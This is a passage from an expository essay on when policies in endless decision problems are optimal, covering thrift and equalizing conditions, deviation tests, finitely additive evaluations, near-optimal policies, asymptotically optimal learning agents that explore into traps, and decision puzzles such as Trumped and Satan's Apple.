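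Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage introduced the two conditions in 1965 in *How to Gamble If You Must*. They used an unusual theory of probability, in which the chance that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs need not equal the sum of their probabilities. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated their ideas in the standard theory. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that the result holds "in great generality". For example, it does not require discounting or bounded rewards.

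### The two buttons again

For both buttons with γ = 1, the value available at the start is 1. The table shows where it goes under several policies.

| Policy | Collected | Lost | Left uncollected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: press at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: toss a coin each stage, press on heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: press at stage *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1)² | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A: never press | 0 | 0 | 1 |
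| B: press at stage 5 | 31/32 | 1/32 | 0 |
| B: toss a coin each stage, press on heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B: never press | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In version A, no action loses anything. Pressing earns 1, and the agent can still press for 1 after waiting any number of stages. Every policy is therefore thrifty, and the policies differ only in the last column. The optimal policies are those that are certain to press eventually. An agent that never presses makes no mistake at any stage, but it never collects the reward of 1 that remains available.

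In version B, pressing at stage *t* gives up (1/2)^*t*, because a value of 1 was still within reach. Waiting loses nothing, so never pressing is the only thrifty policy, but it collects nothing. Every other policy has some chance of pressing, and so loses some value. So no policy is optimal, and we would need some other standard to choose among them.

*Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) gives an example with only three states, so the problem doesn't require the infinitely many states of version B. In the first state, the agent chooses a number *a*, which can be 0 or as small as it likes. It then moves with probability *a* to a state that pays 1, and with probability up to √*a* to a state that pays 2. Either move ends the run. Otherwise it stays where it is and chooses again. If it always sets *a* = 0.01 and uses the full √*a*, it gets 1.91 on average. With *a* = 0.0001 it gets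 1.99, and the optimal value is 2. Any *a* above 0 has a loss of exactly *a*. Setting *a* = 0 has no loss, but it keeps the agent in the first state forever, earning nothing.

The trouble here comes from the infinitely many settings of *a*. Hordijk proves that if there are finitely many states and actions, and the expected sum of the rewards' absolute values is finite under every policy, then some stationary policy is optimal. Version A meets these conditions, so it has an optimal policy, but taking only actions with no loss is not enough to find it.

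### Testing one change at a time

To call waiting harmless in version A, we have to assume that the agent will do as well as possible afterwards. For an agent that never presses, the assumption is false. A different test uses what the agent will actually do. We change one action, let the agent return to its policy from the next stage on, and check whether its expected reward has gone up. The policy π passes if, for every state s and every action a,

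V^π(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E V^π(s′).

This condition is the thrift test with V^π in place of V*. It must also hold in states that the agent never reaches under π. In game theory, the *one-shot deviation principle* is the claim that if no single change of action helps, then no larger change helps either, so this condition is all we need to check.

The policy of never pressing button A fails because it is worth 0, and pressing once would earn 1. The policy that presses with probability 1/(*t* + 1)² at stage *t* also fails, because pressing now is worth 1 and following the policy is worth less. In version B every policy fails, as it should, because none is optimal. For example, an agent that presses at stage 5, and at any later stage if it has not yet pressed, would gain 1/64 by waiting until stage 6.

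But an agent can pass this test and still do badly. *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) describes an agent in a state where staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives −1. After it leaves, all rewards are 0. Suppose that its policy is to leave at once, for a total reward of −1. If it stays one stage and then follows its policy, the total is still −1, and the same is true if it stays for a thousand stages. No finite number of changes to the policy improves the total, but staying forever raises it to 0.

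The thrift test finds this mistake immediately. The optimal value is 0, so paying 1 has a loss of 1.

### Why the two tests fail in opposite cases

Ross compares two results from the 1960s. David Blackwell studied *positive* problems, in which no reward is negative, and proved that a policy is optimal if and only if it passes the test of single changes. Ralph Strauch studied *negative* problems, in which no reward is positive, so the agent only tries to limit its losses. He proved that a policy is optimal if all its actions attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Neither result holds for the other kind of problem.

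The reason lies in what happens after a deviation stops. Suppose that π passes the test of single changes, and compare it with some other policy g. Following g for one stage and then returning to π is no better than following π throughout. Repeating this comparison shows the same for two stages, three stages, and any number n:

V^π(s) ≥ (expected reward from g over n stages) + γⁿ E V^π(sₙ₊₁), with the state sₙ₊₁ reached under g.

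If no reward is negative, the last term is at least zero, so we can drop it. Then π is worth at least as much as the first n stages of g for every n, and therefore at least as much as all of g.

In Ross's example, g is the policy of staying forever, and the last term is −1 for every n because the returning agent always loses 1 when it leaves. The inequality becomes −1 ≥ 0 − 1, which is true at every stage. It never shows that g is better by 1, because the agent avoids the final loss only if it follows g forever.

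A thrifty policy is optimal in a negative problem but may not be in a positive one. Because a thrifty policy has no losses, its expected reward over n stages equals V*(s) minus the expected optimal value that remains. In a negative problem the remaining value is never above zero, so the policy's expected reward is at least V*(s) for every n, and the policy is optimal. In a positive problem the remaining value may be above zero, and the agent may never collect it.

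Blackwell's result is useful in practice because it lets us check one action at a time instead of comparing a policy with every other policy. Ross applies it to a gambler who wants to reach a fortune of N before going broke, and who wins each bet with probability p. Reaching N earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, which makes the problem positive. If p = 0.6, N = 10 and the gambler starts with 5, always betting 1 reaches the goal with probability 0.884. Betting 2 once and then going back to bets of 1 lowers this to 0.861. Ross shows that when p is at least 1/2, a single larger bet never improves the gambler's chances, whatever the current fortune. By Blackwell's result, always betting 1 is therefore at least as good as every other strategy, including those that depend on the whole history of wins and losses.

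In many problems, rewards can be positive or negative, and an agent can then pass both tests and still fail. Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 but also puts the agent in Ross's state, where staying gives 0 and leaving gives −1. The agent's policy is never to press, and to leave immediately if it is ever in that state. Waiting has no loss, because the agent could still press later and then stay forever, for a total of 1. Changing the policy to press once would not help, because the agent would get 1 for pressing and then −1 for leaving, as its policy requires. So the agent never takes an action that has a loss, and no single change would improve its policy, but it gets a total of 0 when it could have got 1.

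The full theorem still gives the right answer here, since a value of 1 stays uncollected forever. Hordijk's version allows both positive and negative rewards, again requiring that the expected sum of their absolute values be finite. For a long time, though, there was no common theory of discounted, positive and negative problems. Feinberg writes in *Total Reward Criteria* that the results for the three differ so much that it was not even clear how to formulate unified ones, and that textbooks treated them separately.

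### When are single-stage tests enough?

The simplest sufficient condition is a discount factor γ below 1 and bounded rewards. If every reward lies between −R and R, the rewards after the first n stages contribute at most γⁿR/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which tends to zero as n grows. Every policy is then equalizing, so a thrifty policy is optimal. For the same reason, the term that made the test of single changes fail in Ross's example vanishes, so that test is also enough to establish optimality.

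The Bellman equation also has only one bounded solution in this case, whereas without discounting it can have many. For button A before the press, the undiscounted equation is V = max(1, V). Every number from 1 upward satisfies it, though the optimal value is 1. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes V = max(1, 0.99V), which only 1 satisfies. Sudderth derives this uniqueness from the fact that errors shrink with each update when γ is below 1, which is also why repeated estimates of the values converge.

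With discounting, the agent that never presses button A incurs a loss each time it waits, though it ends up no better off. With γ = 0.99, waiting loses 0.01 at the first stage and a discounted 0.0099 at the second, and the losses over the whole run add up to 1, the value the agent never collects. Each mistake can now be detected at a single stage, but the losses get smaller as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.999999, no loss is larger than a millionth, and a designer who ignores differences that small would still approve an agent that never presses.

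Some problems have the second property without discounting. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) analyses a game in which one player steers a random process and the other decides when to stop it. Every steering strategy in this game is equalizing, so any thrifty one is optimal.

#### Continuity at infinity

Game theorists use a more general condition, *continuity at infinity*, under which the distant future hardly affects a player's payoff. For any margin, however small, there must be a stage n such that any two runs that agree up to stage n differ in payoff by at most that margin. With rewards between −R and R and γ below 1, two runs that agree for n stages differ by at most 2γⁿR/(1 − γ), so the condition holds. It fails for button A without discounting, because a run in which the agent presses at stage n + 1 and one in which it never presses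 are identical for n stages but differ in payoff by 1, however large n is. Philosophers call this failure *discontinuity at infinity* and usually discuss it through a puzzle named Satan's Apple.

Continuity at infinity makes the one-shot deviation principle true in endless games. Suppose a player could gain 0.1 by changing their strategy, perhaps at infinitely many stages. By continuity, there is a stage after which the player's actions can change their payoff by at most 0.05. If we undo all the changes after that stage, the player still gains at least 0.05 from changes at finitely many stages. At the last of these stages, either the change helps by itself, in which case the test of single changes detects it, or we can undo it without reducing the gain. Working backward, we must eventually reach a single change that helps, because undoing all of them would leave no gain.

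An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if no player could gain by changing strategy after any history, including histories that the players' strategies never produce. According to He and Sun (2020), *Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983) covered games with finitely many actions and no last stage, under the now-usual assumption of continuity at infinity. In an *approximate* equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Fudenberg and Levine also showed that the equilibria of an endless game are limits of approximate equilibria of the same game cut off at a finite stage, as the cutoff moves later and ε shrinks.

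Approximate equilibria explain why steady cooperation can survive in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in any version with a known last round. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the game lasts a hundred rounds, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect from then on. The best either player can do is to defect in the last round, for 4 instead of 3. Valued from the first round, that extra 1 is worth 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. Cooperation isn't an exact equilibrium of the hundred-round game, but a player can gain only this small amount by deviating, and the amount shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

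#### The transversality condition

Economists who study saving and investment often use a different pair of conditions. One is the *Euler equation*, which holds when an agent cannot gain by moving a little of a resource between consecutive stages. Suppose an agent has one litre of fuel, which it can never replace. Burning *c* litres at a stage gives a reward of √*c*, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The equation then holds if the agent burns 0.81 times as much fuel at each stage as at the stage before.

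One plan that satisfies the Euler equation burns 0.19 litres at the first stage and exactly one litre over the endless run. Another starts with 0.10 litres and never uses more than 0.53 litres in all. Both plans burn 0.81 times as much at each stage as at the one before, so no shift between neighbouring stages would improve either. The first plan is worth 2.29 and the second 1.66.

Economists add a *transversality condition* to rule out the second plan. For a problem like this one, it requires that the discounted value per litre of a little extra fuel, multiplied by the amount of fuel left, tend to zero. Under the second plan, extra fuel at every stage is worth 1.58 per litre, discounted to the start. About 0.47 litres are never used, so the product tends to 0.75 and the condition fails. Under the first plan, the fuel runs out in the limit and the product tends to zero.

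Karatzas and Sudderth examine how this pair of conditions relates to thrift and equalizing. Each pair has one condition on single stages and one on the limit, but the two single-stage conditions don't rule out the same plans. In the fuel problem the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the second plan is equalizing. It isn't thrifty, because burning only 0.10 litres out of a full litre has a loss of 0.02 at the first stage. The Euler equation doesn't detect that loss because it tests only shifts between neighbouring stages, not burning more in total. So even with discounting and bounded rewards, whether a single-stage test is enough depends on which changes it covers.

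#### Rewards that outgrow the discount

A discount factor below 1 does not prevent this if rewards grow quickly enough. Suppose a press at stage *t* gives a reward of 2^*t*, and γ = 0.9. Each stage of waiting doubles the reward and discounts it by a further 10%, so the discounted value grows by a factor of 1.8. It is 2 for a press at the first stage, 3.6 at the second, and about 397 at the tenth. The optimal value is infinite and waiting always looks better than pressing, but an agent that always waits gets no reward.

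The example still holds if every run ends. If γ = 0.9 stands for a 10 per cent chance of ending after each stage, the run is certain to stop, and an agent that always prefers to wait gets nothing in every run. An agent that plans to press at stage 100 has about a 0.003 per cent chance of getting there, but the payment at that stage is so large that the plan's expected value is about 4 × 10²⁵.

The dividing line is a payment that grows by one ninth per stage, which exactly cancels the discount because 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. If the payment starts at 1, the problem is the same as button A. Pressing is worth 1 at any stage, and waiting forever is thrifty but earns 0. In Ross's example, a cost grows at the same rate. The fee for leaving rises by one ninth per stage, and the run has a 10 per cent chance of ending for free after each stage, so paying now costs as much in expectation as planning to pay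 one stage later. An agent that pays at once passes the test of single changes, although it could have waited at no cost for a run that was certain to end. Ross's condition for the test to work in negative problems is therefore stricter than certain termination. Under every policy, the run must reach a cost-free final state within some fixed number of stages.

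## What can be asked of a policy when no policy is best?

Neither Button B nor Hordijk's three-state example has a best policy, but Button B has infinitely many states and Hordijk's example has infinitely many actions. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy under discounted or average reward. Under other ways of valuing an endless run, even a tiny problem can lack a best policy.

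### Three states and no best policy

Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) describe such a problem, "even-or-odd", in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*. At each odd stage the agent chooses between "now", which gives a reward of 1 at this stage and 0 at the next, and "later", which gives 0 at this stage and 1 at the next. At even stages it has no choice. The problem has three states, one for the choice and two for the reward at the next stage, and nothing in it is random.

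The evaluation gives each stage weight zero, as a long-run average does, but gives all the stages together weight 1. Ordinary weights can't do this, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero. *Finitely additive* weights can, because they only have to add up correctly when we combine finitely many sets of stages. For example, the odd stages can have total weight 1/2 and the even stages 1/2, although each stage has weight zero. The value of a stream of 0s and 1s is the weight of the set of stages where it equals 1.

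In even-or-odd, half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd stages. The other half lies entirely on the multiples of 2, but also entirely on the multiples of 4, on the multiples of 8, and so on for every power of 2. This would be impossible with ordinary weights, because no stage is a multiple of every power of 2. Flesch and colleagues spread the weight evenly over the multiples of 2, then of 4, then of 8, and prove that this sequence of weightings has a limit point with the required property.

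Let σ_n be the policy that chooses "later" just before every multiple of 2^*n* and "now" at every other odd stage. It gets a reward of 1 at every multiple of 2^*n*, which secures all of the even half. It gives up one in every 2^(*n*−1) odd stages, so its total value is

½ × (1 − (1/2)^(*n*−1)) + ½ × 1 = 1 − (1/2)^*n*.

This is also the reward for pressing button B at stage *n*. No policy can be worth more than 1, so the optimal value is 1.

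However, no policy attains it. A policy worth 1 would need an expected reward above 1/2 on a set of stages W that has all the weight of both the odd half and the even half. The rewards at an odd stage and the next stage add up to 1, so W cannot contain both. If W contains a positive share of the multiples of some 2^*n*, it excludes the odd stages just before those multiples, and the policy loses some of the odd half. If W contains no positive share of the multiples of any power of 2, it has weight zero in every weighting of the sequence, and so at the limit point, and the policy loses the even half. Randomising doesn't help, because the argument uses only expected rewards.

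As *n* grows, σ_n agrees with "always choose now" for longer and longer. But that policy is worth only 1/2, because it collects nothing from the even half, so the value is again discontinuous at infinity.

### The time value of money

Always choosing "now" produces the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, while σ₂ produces 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, …. The running total of the first stream is never below that of the second, so σ₂ only delays some of the 1s. Yet under the even-or-odd weights, σ₂ has value 3/4 and always choosing "now" has value 1/2.

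Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, rules this out with the *time value of money principle*, which says that one stream must be at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. The principle is natural when saving is costless, since an agent that receives money early can keep it. A simpler rule, that a single reward should never be worth more for coming later, would not exclude the even-or-odd weights, because they give every single reward a value of zero and favor delay only when infinitely many rewards are delayed.

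Neyman calls an evaluation *patient* if it depends only on the distant future. He proves that if a patient evaluation is additive across streams and respects the principle, the value it gives a stream lies between the lower and upper limits of the stream's running average. In even-or-odd, every pair of stages yields a total of 1, so every policy's running average tends to 1/2. Every such evaluation therefore values all policies at 1/2, and all are optimal.

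By Neyman's theorem, as Flesch and colleagues restate it, every finite Markov decision process has a stationary policy that is optimal for all of these patient evaluations at once, and any Blackwell-optimal policy will do. A designer who accepts the principle therefore doesn't have to choose among them. Without the principle, a problem may have a best policy but no stationary policy that is best. In even-or-odd, for example, if half the weight lies on stages 1, 5, 9, … and half on stages 4, 8, 12, …, alternating between "now" and "later" earns 1, but every stationary policy earns 1/2.

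The even-or-odd weights are unlikely to be anyone's real objective, but a more ordinary objective can also lack a best policy if it counts both the near and the distant future. Neyman suggests such mixtures for problems like global warming. Flesch and colleagues give an example in which half the evaluation is a discounted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the other half can be the long-run average. The agent earns 1 per stage until it switches. It earns nothing at the stage when it switches, and 3/2 per stage forever afterwards. If it switches at stage *n*, the run is worth 5/4 − (1/2)^(*n*+2), while never switching is worth 1. Switching one stage later is always better, because the long-run average stays the same and the lost reward has less weight. This evaluation respects the time value of money, but no policy attains the value of 5/4.

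### Settling for nearly optimal

The usual requirement is that the policy be *ε-optimal*, meaning that its value is within ε of the optimal value. If the optimal value is finite, such a policy exists for every ε above 0, by the definition of the optimal value. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the last example can switch at stage 5 or later, and an agent with button B can press at stage 7 or later.

Neyman thinks that economists have put too much emphasis on exact optimisation, since nobody knows their own objective exactly. In his example, the designer knows only that the weights on the stages never rise over time and are all below 0.01. The agent can choose the steady stream 1, 1, 1, … or, for any *k*, a stream that gives 2 at the first stage and at the first *k* even stages, and 0 at all others. Whatever the weights are, the stream with a large enough *k* beats the steady stream, so the steady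 stream is never optimal. But it is always within 0.02 of the best, while each of the others is worth almost nothing if enough of the weight falls on distant stages.

Neyman proves that every finite Markov decision process has policies of this robust kind. For any ε > 0 and any evaluation that respects the time value of money, including mixtures, some policy is ε-optimal for that evaluation and for all others close enough to it. His proof also shows how to find one. The agent plans the early stages by working backward from a cutoff, then follows a Blackwell-optimal policy. The cutoff is late enough that the individual stages after it have little combined weight. For each ε, there is a finite list of policies that contains an ε-optimal policy for every such evaluation.

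The choice of ε is still arbitrary, and so is the choice among the policies that qualify. Pressing button B at stage 7 and pressing it at stage seven million are both 0.01-optimal. A small ε doesn't rule out rare disasters, since a policy that would otherwise earn 1 can earn nothing in one run out of a hundred and still be 0.01-optimal. ε also has to limit the loss over the whole run, because an agent that never presses button B loses nothing at any single stage.

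### Deadlines, thresholds and coin tosses

A fixed deadline replaces the endless problem with one that stops at stage *N*. An agent with button B should press at that stage, so the owner knows when the press will come. But *N* is arbitrary, since *N* + 1 would have been better, and the plan may include behaviour that makes sense only if the world ends at *N*. For example, the robot vacuum's choice to clean on a low battery in its last hour is a mistake if another hour follows.

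The deadline also has to be a fixed date. Suppose an agent always plans for the next ten stages, including the present one. At stage 1 it plans to press button B at stage 10, at stage 2 it plans to press it at stage 11, and so on. Every plan includes a press, but the agent never presses the button.

A designer can instead set a threshold and accept any policy that reaches it. With a threshold of 0.9, pressing button B at stage 4 is good enough, because it earns 0.9375. Unlike ε-optimality, this standard doesn't require knowing the optimal value. The threshold may also come from outside the problem, for instance from a contract that specifies a minimum rate of deliveries, in which case it is less arbitrary than ε or *N*. However, the standard doesn't determine which of the acceptable policies to choose, and if the designer sets the threshold at 1 for button B, no policy reaches it.

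The agent could also leave the stopping time to chance. The coin-tossing policy has no fixed date for pressing but is certain to press eventually. With button B, its expected reward is 2/3, less than the 3/4 from pressing at stage 2. The value of a random stopping time is a weighted average of the rewards for stopping at each stage. If that average is finite, stopping at some fixed stage does at least as well, so randomising can't improve on the best fixed plans.

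It can do so when rewards have no upper limit. Suppose pressing at stage *t* pays 2^*t*. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each stage and presses on heads has an expected reward of

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. It presses with probability 1, after two stages on average. No fixed stage has an infinite expected reward, so by that measure the coin is better than all of them, and no policy can beat it.

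This kind of optimality guarantees very little about an actual run. Half of all runs pay only 2, and one in 512 pays more than 1,000. Waiting one extra stage before the first toss would double the payment in every run, but the expected reward would be infinite either way, so comparing expected rewards gives no reason to wait. The result also depends heavily on the coin's odds, which are arbitrary. If heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward drops from infinity to 6. If the button can never pay more than a million, tossing the fair coin has an expected reward of about 21, while an agent that waits until stage 20 gets the full million.

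### How much does the agent have to remember?

Even when good policies exist, they may need more memory than the designer expects. For the usual criteria in finite problems, the agent only needs to know the present state. Mayr and Munday (2023), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, study problems with infinitely many states, where this is often not enough. Their agent maximises the probability that some measure of its rewards is at least zero in the long run, allowing for shortfalls that shrink to zero.

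In one of their examples the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. In state *k* the agent can stay, for a reward of −1/*k*, or move to the next state, for a reward of −1. The goal is a long-run average reward of at least zero. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state either gets stuck in some state *k*, with an average of −1/*k*, or moves on every time, with an average of −1. An agent that stays *k* times in state *k* before moving on receives a total of −2 there over *k* + 1 stages, so its average tends to zero. When it leaves state 100, its average is about −0.04. To know when to move on, the agent needs only a *step counter*, which records how many stages have passed, or a *reward counter*, which records the total reward so far.

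The table shows what good policies may need in general, according to Mayr and Munday.

| What should be at least zero in the long run | Finitely many moves from each state | Infinitely many moves from some states |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each stage | No memory | Step counter |
| Average reward so far | Both counters | Both counters |
| Total reward so far | Reward counter | Both counters |

Accepting an ε-optimal policy instead of an optimal one does not reduce these requirements, and neither does randomising. A machine with a fixed, finite number of states cannot keep a step counter forever. In practice the counter needs little memory, since 20 binary digits are enough for the first million stages.

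### What if the agent has to learn its environment?

So far the agent has known what its actions do. An agent that has to learn this will make mistakes at first, so it can't be optimal from the start in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask instead that it become optimal eventually. They measure the gap between the discounted value of the agent's policy after each history and the best value still obtainable from that point. For a given class of environments, a policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap tends to zero in every environment in the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time tends to zero in every one. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

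Both definitions describe only a limit, so an agent can behave arbitrarily badly for the first billion stages and still satisfy them. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour. Stronger guarantees are possible when the agent has fewer environments to consider. For finite classes of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of stages at which the agent's value falls short of the best by more than a given amount.

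Lattimore and Hutter consider a much larger class, all the deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this class, because for any such policy, one of the environments gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise. They also prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly optimal under any computable discounting. Suppose that in one environment "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But then it can't detect a second environment, in which every "down" after a long enough run of them gives a reward of 1.

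With an ordinary discount factor, an agent that explores at random can achieve the weak version. Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts a burst of random actions at stage *t* with probability 1/*t*, and the bursts slowly get longer. It spends only about a hundred of its first million stages exploring, but it never stops exploring for good. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can also achieve the strong version. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the new agent explores at random, with a probability that tends to zero. At any late stage, it is very unlikely to explore soon, so its expected loss is small.

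#### Exploring into a trap

The gap at each stage is measured from wherever the agent is then. If the agent has entered a state that it can't leave and where every reward is 0, the best obtainable value is also 0, so the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count such an agent as optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that pursuing asymptotic optimality leads agents into such traps. They assume that the true environment offers no way to keep rewards close to the maximum forever. For any computable course of action, such as pressing a particular sequence of buttons whenever a red light is on, and however often the agent has tried it, there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but in which one more try leads to maximal rewards forever.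 A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so if the red light keeps coming on, it tries the sequence infinitely often.

Suppose one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can therefore escape destruction only if, from some time on, it has no recognisable way of bringing it about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because in the real world an agent so limited could do very little. They prove that every strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

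Researchers already knew that agents with *sublinear regret* fall into traps. These agents must eventually do as well, on average, as the best policy could have done from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality is less demanding because it requires only the best performance possible from the agent's present position, but it still makes the agent try everything. Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely, because it excludes the failures that matter most.

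An agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs can stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action pays 0 until some unknown stage and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never pay. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always playing safe. If the agent tries it at stage 100 and gets nothing, it believes the chance that the action will ever pay is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss a better reward forever, and whether it does depends on its initial beliefs, which the designer has to choose. Cohen and colleagues regard giving up as reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

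They also propose a different standard, which is to do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible, it performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designer must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster that exploration might.

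## Can an agent ruin itself by a series of reasonable choices?

An agent that explores can destroy itself because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. But philosophers and economists have also described agents that know exactly how their situation works, have a good reason for each choice, and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at every stage. In some of these cases the agent's preferences change along the way, but the cases where they stay the same are more puzzling.

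### Always planning to act at the next stage

Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, considers an agent with a single task, which it can do at any stage or never. The task costs 1 when the agent does it and yields 5 at the next stage. The agent has an ordinary discount factor γ of 0.8, but it also multiplies everything in the future, near or distant, by an extra 0.5. At any stage, its options have these values:

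- Doing the task now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.
- Doing it at the next stage is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 5) = 1.2.
- Doing it two stages from now is worth 0.96, and each further stage of delay lowers the value by a fifth.
- Never doing it is worth 0.

The agent therefore wants to do the task at the next stage and no later. When that stage comes, the same values apply, so it prefers to wait again. If it wrongly expects each time that it will act at the next stage, it never acts and gets 0, even though at every stage it would rather do the task immediately than never.

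The extra factor makes the agent abandon its plan. Without the factor, doing the task now would be worth 3 and doing it at the next stage 2.4, so the agent would have no reason to wait. Any extra factor between 1/4 and 5/8 has the same effect as 0.5.

To ruin itself this way, the agent must also fail to foresee its later preferences. If it foresaw them, it might expect that waiting now would mean waiting two stages, which is worth only 0.96, and so act at once. Asheim doubts that people behave in such patterns, and instead has the self-aware agent act with probability 1/2 at every stage. Waiting is then worth exactly 1, the same as acting, so the agent is willing to choose at random.

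The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin explained endless delay by supposing that the agent overestimates its future extra factor. An agent that expects this factor to be above 5/8 from the next stage on is sure that it will act then, however often it has been wrong. Asheim proposes a less stubborn agent, which mistakenly thinks that its present preferences may persist. If it puts the chance of this at 1/2 or more, it always postpones the task, and it can blame each delay on bad luck. But by its own estimate, the chance of ten such delays in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. Asheim concedes that it is extreme for an agent never to revise such a belief, but doesn't consider it irrational.

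This agent would benefit from *binding*, or fixing its later choices now so that it can't revise them. If it bound itself to do the task at the next stage, it would get the 1.2 it wants. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted.

### One day in Hell for two in Heaven

An agent whose preferences stay the same has no such reason to distrust its later choices, but it can still put off a reward forever. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine called EverBetter that improves every day. An immortal owner always does better to wait another day, so an owner who follows this reasoning never drinks it. Button B poses the same problem.

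*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) discusses a harsher puzzle called "Trumped". Donald Trump has arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of that day, God offers the same deal again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he has already earned. Donald accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

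Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Donald accepts *n* deals and then stops, he spends *n* days in Hell and 2*n* in Heaven, for a total of *n*. Each additional deal adds 1 to the total, provided he stops afterwards.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. They add that the story omits details he would need, such as whether God returns after a refusal. If a refusal ends the offers permanently, Donald should accept today's deal if he expects to refuse tomorrow's. If he expects to accept every later deal, he should refuse today's, because otherwise he will never get to Heaven. So he can spend eternity in Hell only if he keeps misjudging what he will do, much like the procrastinator. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, gives a similar answer to "Jacob's Ladder",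 a puzzle about an agent who is offered one favourable bet after another and loses his stake if he never stops. An agent who is certain that he will never stop has reason to refuse the present bet, while one who isn't certain hasn't foreseen his loss.

Discounting would also prevent Donald's ruin. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, his best plan is to accept twenty deals, and he will have no reason to take the twenty-first when God offers it.

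The online essay *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* attributes the puzzle to the unlimited supply of options, none of which is best, rather than to the lack of an upper limit on Donald's possible totals. Donald has to turn down a deal at some point, and that deal will be advantageous whichever point he picks. The next puzzle supports this view, because its payoffs are bounded.

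### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes finitely many, nothing bad happens. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she can still eat the pieces she took. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and leaving the Garden at −10. Taking the first *n* pieces is then worth 1 − (1/2)^*n*, the same as button B at stage *n*. Taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

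Satan points out that Eve does better to take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets extra apple without any penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave with or without the first piece, so she still gains by taking it. Taking the piece is therefore the *dominant* option. The same holds for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

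#### Deciding all at once

Suppose Eve has to announce every piece she will take in a single decision. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why Satan's argument then seems convincing by comparing it with getting dressed. Someone has finitely many outfits and a pair of green trousers that looks better than any other pair, whatever else they wear. Some outfit must be best, and switching to the green trousers would improve any outfit without them, so they should wear the green trousers.

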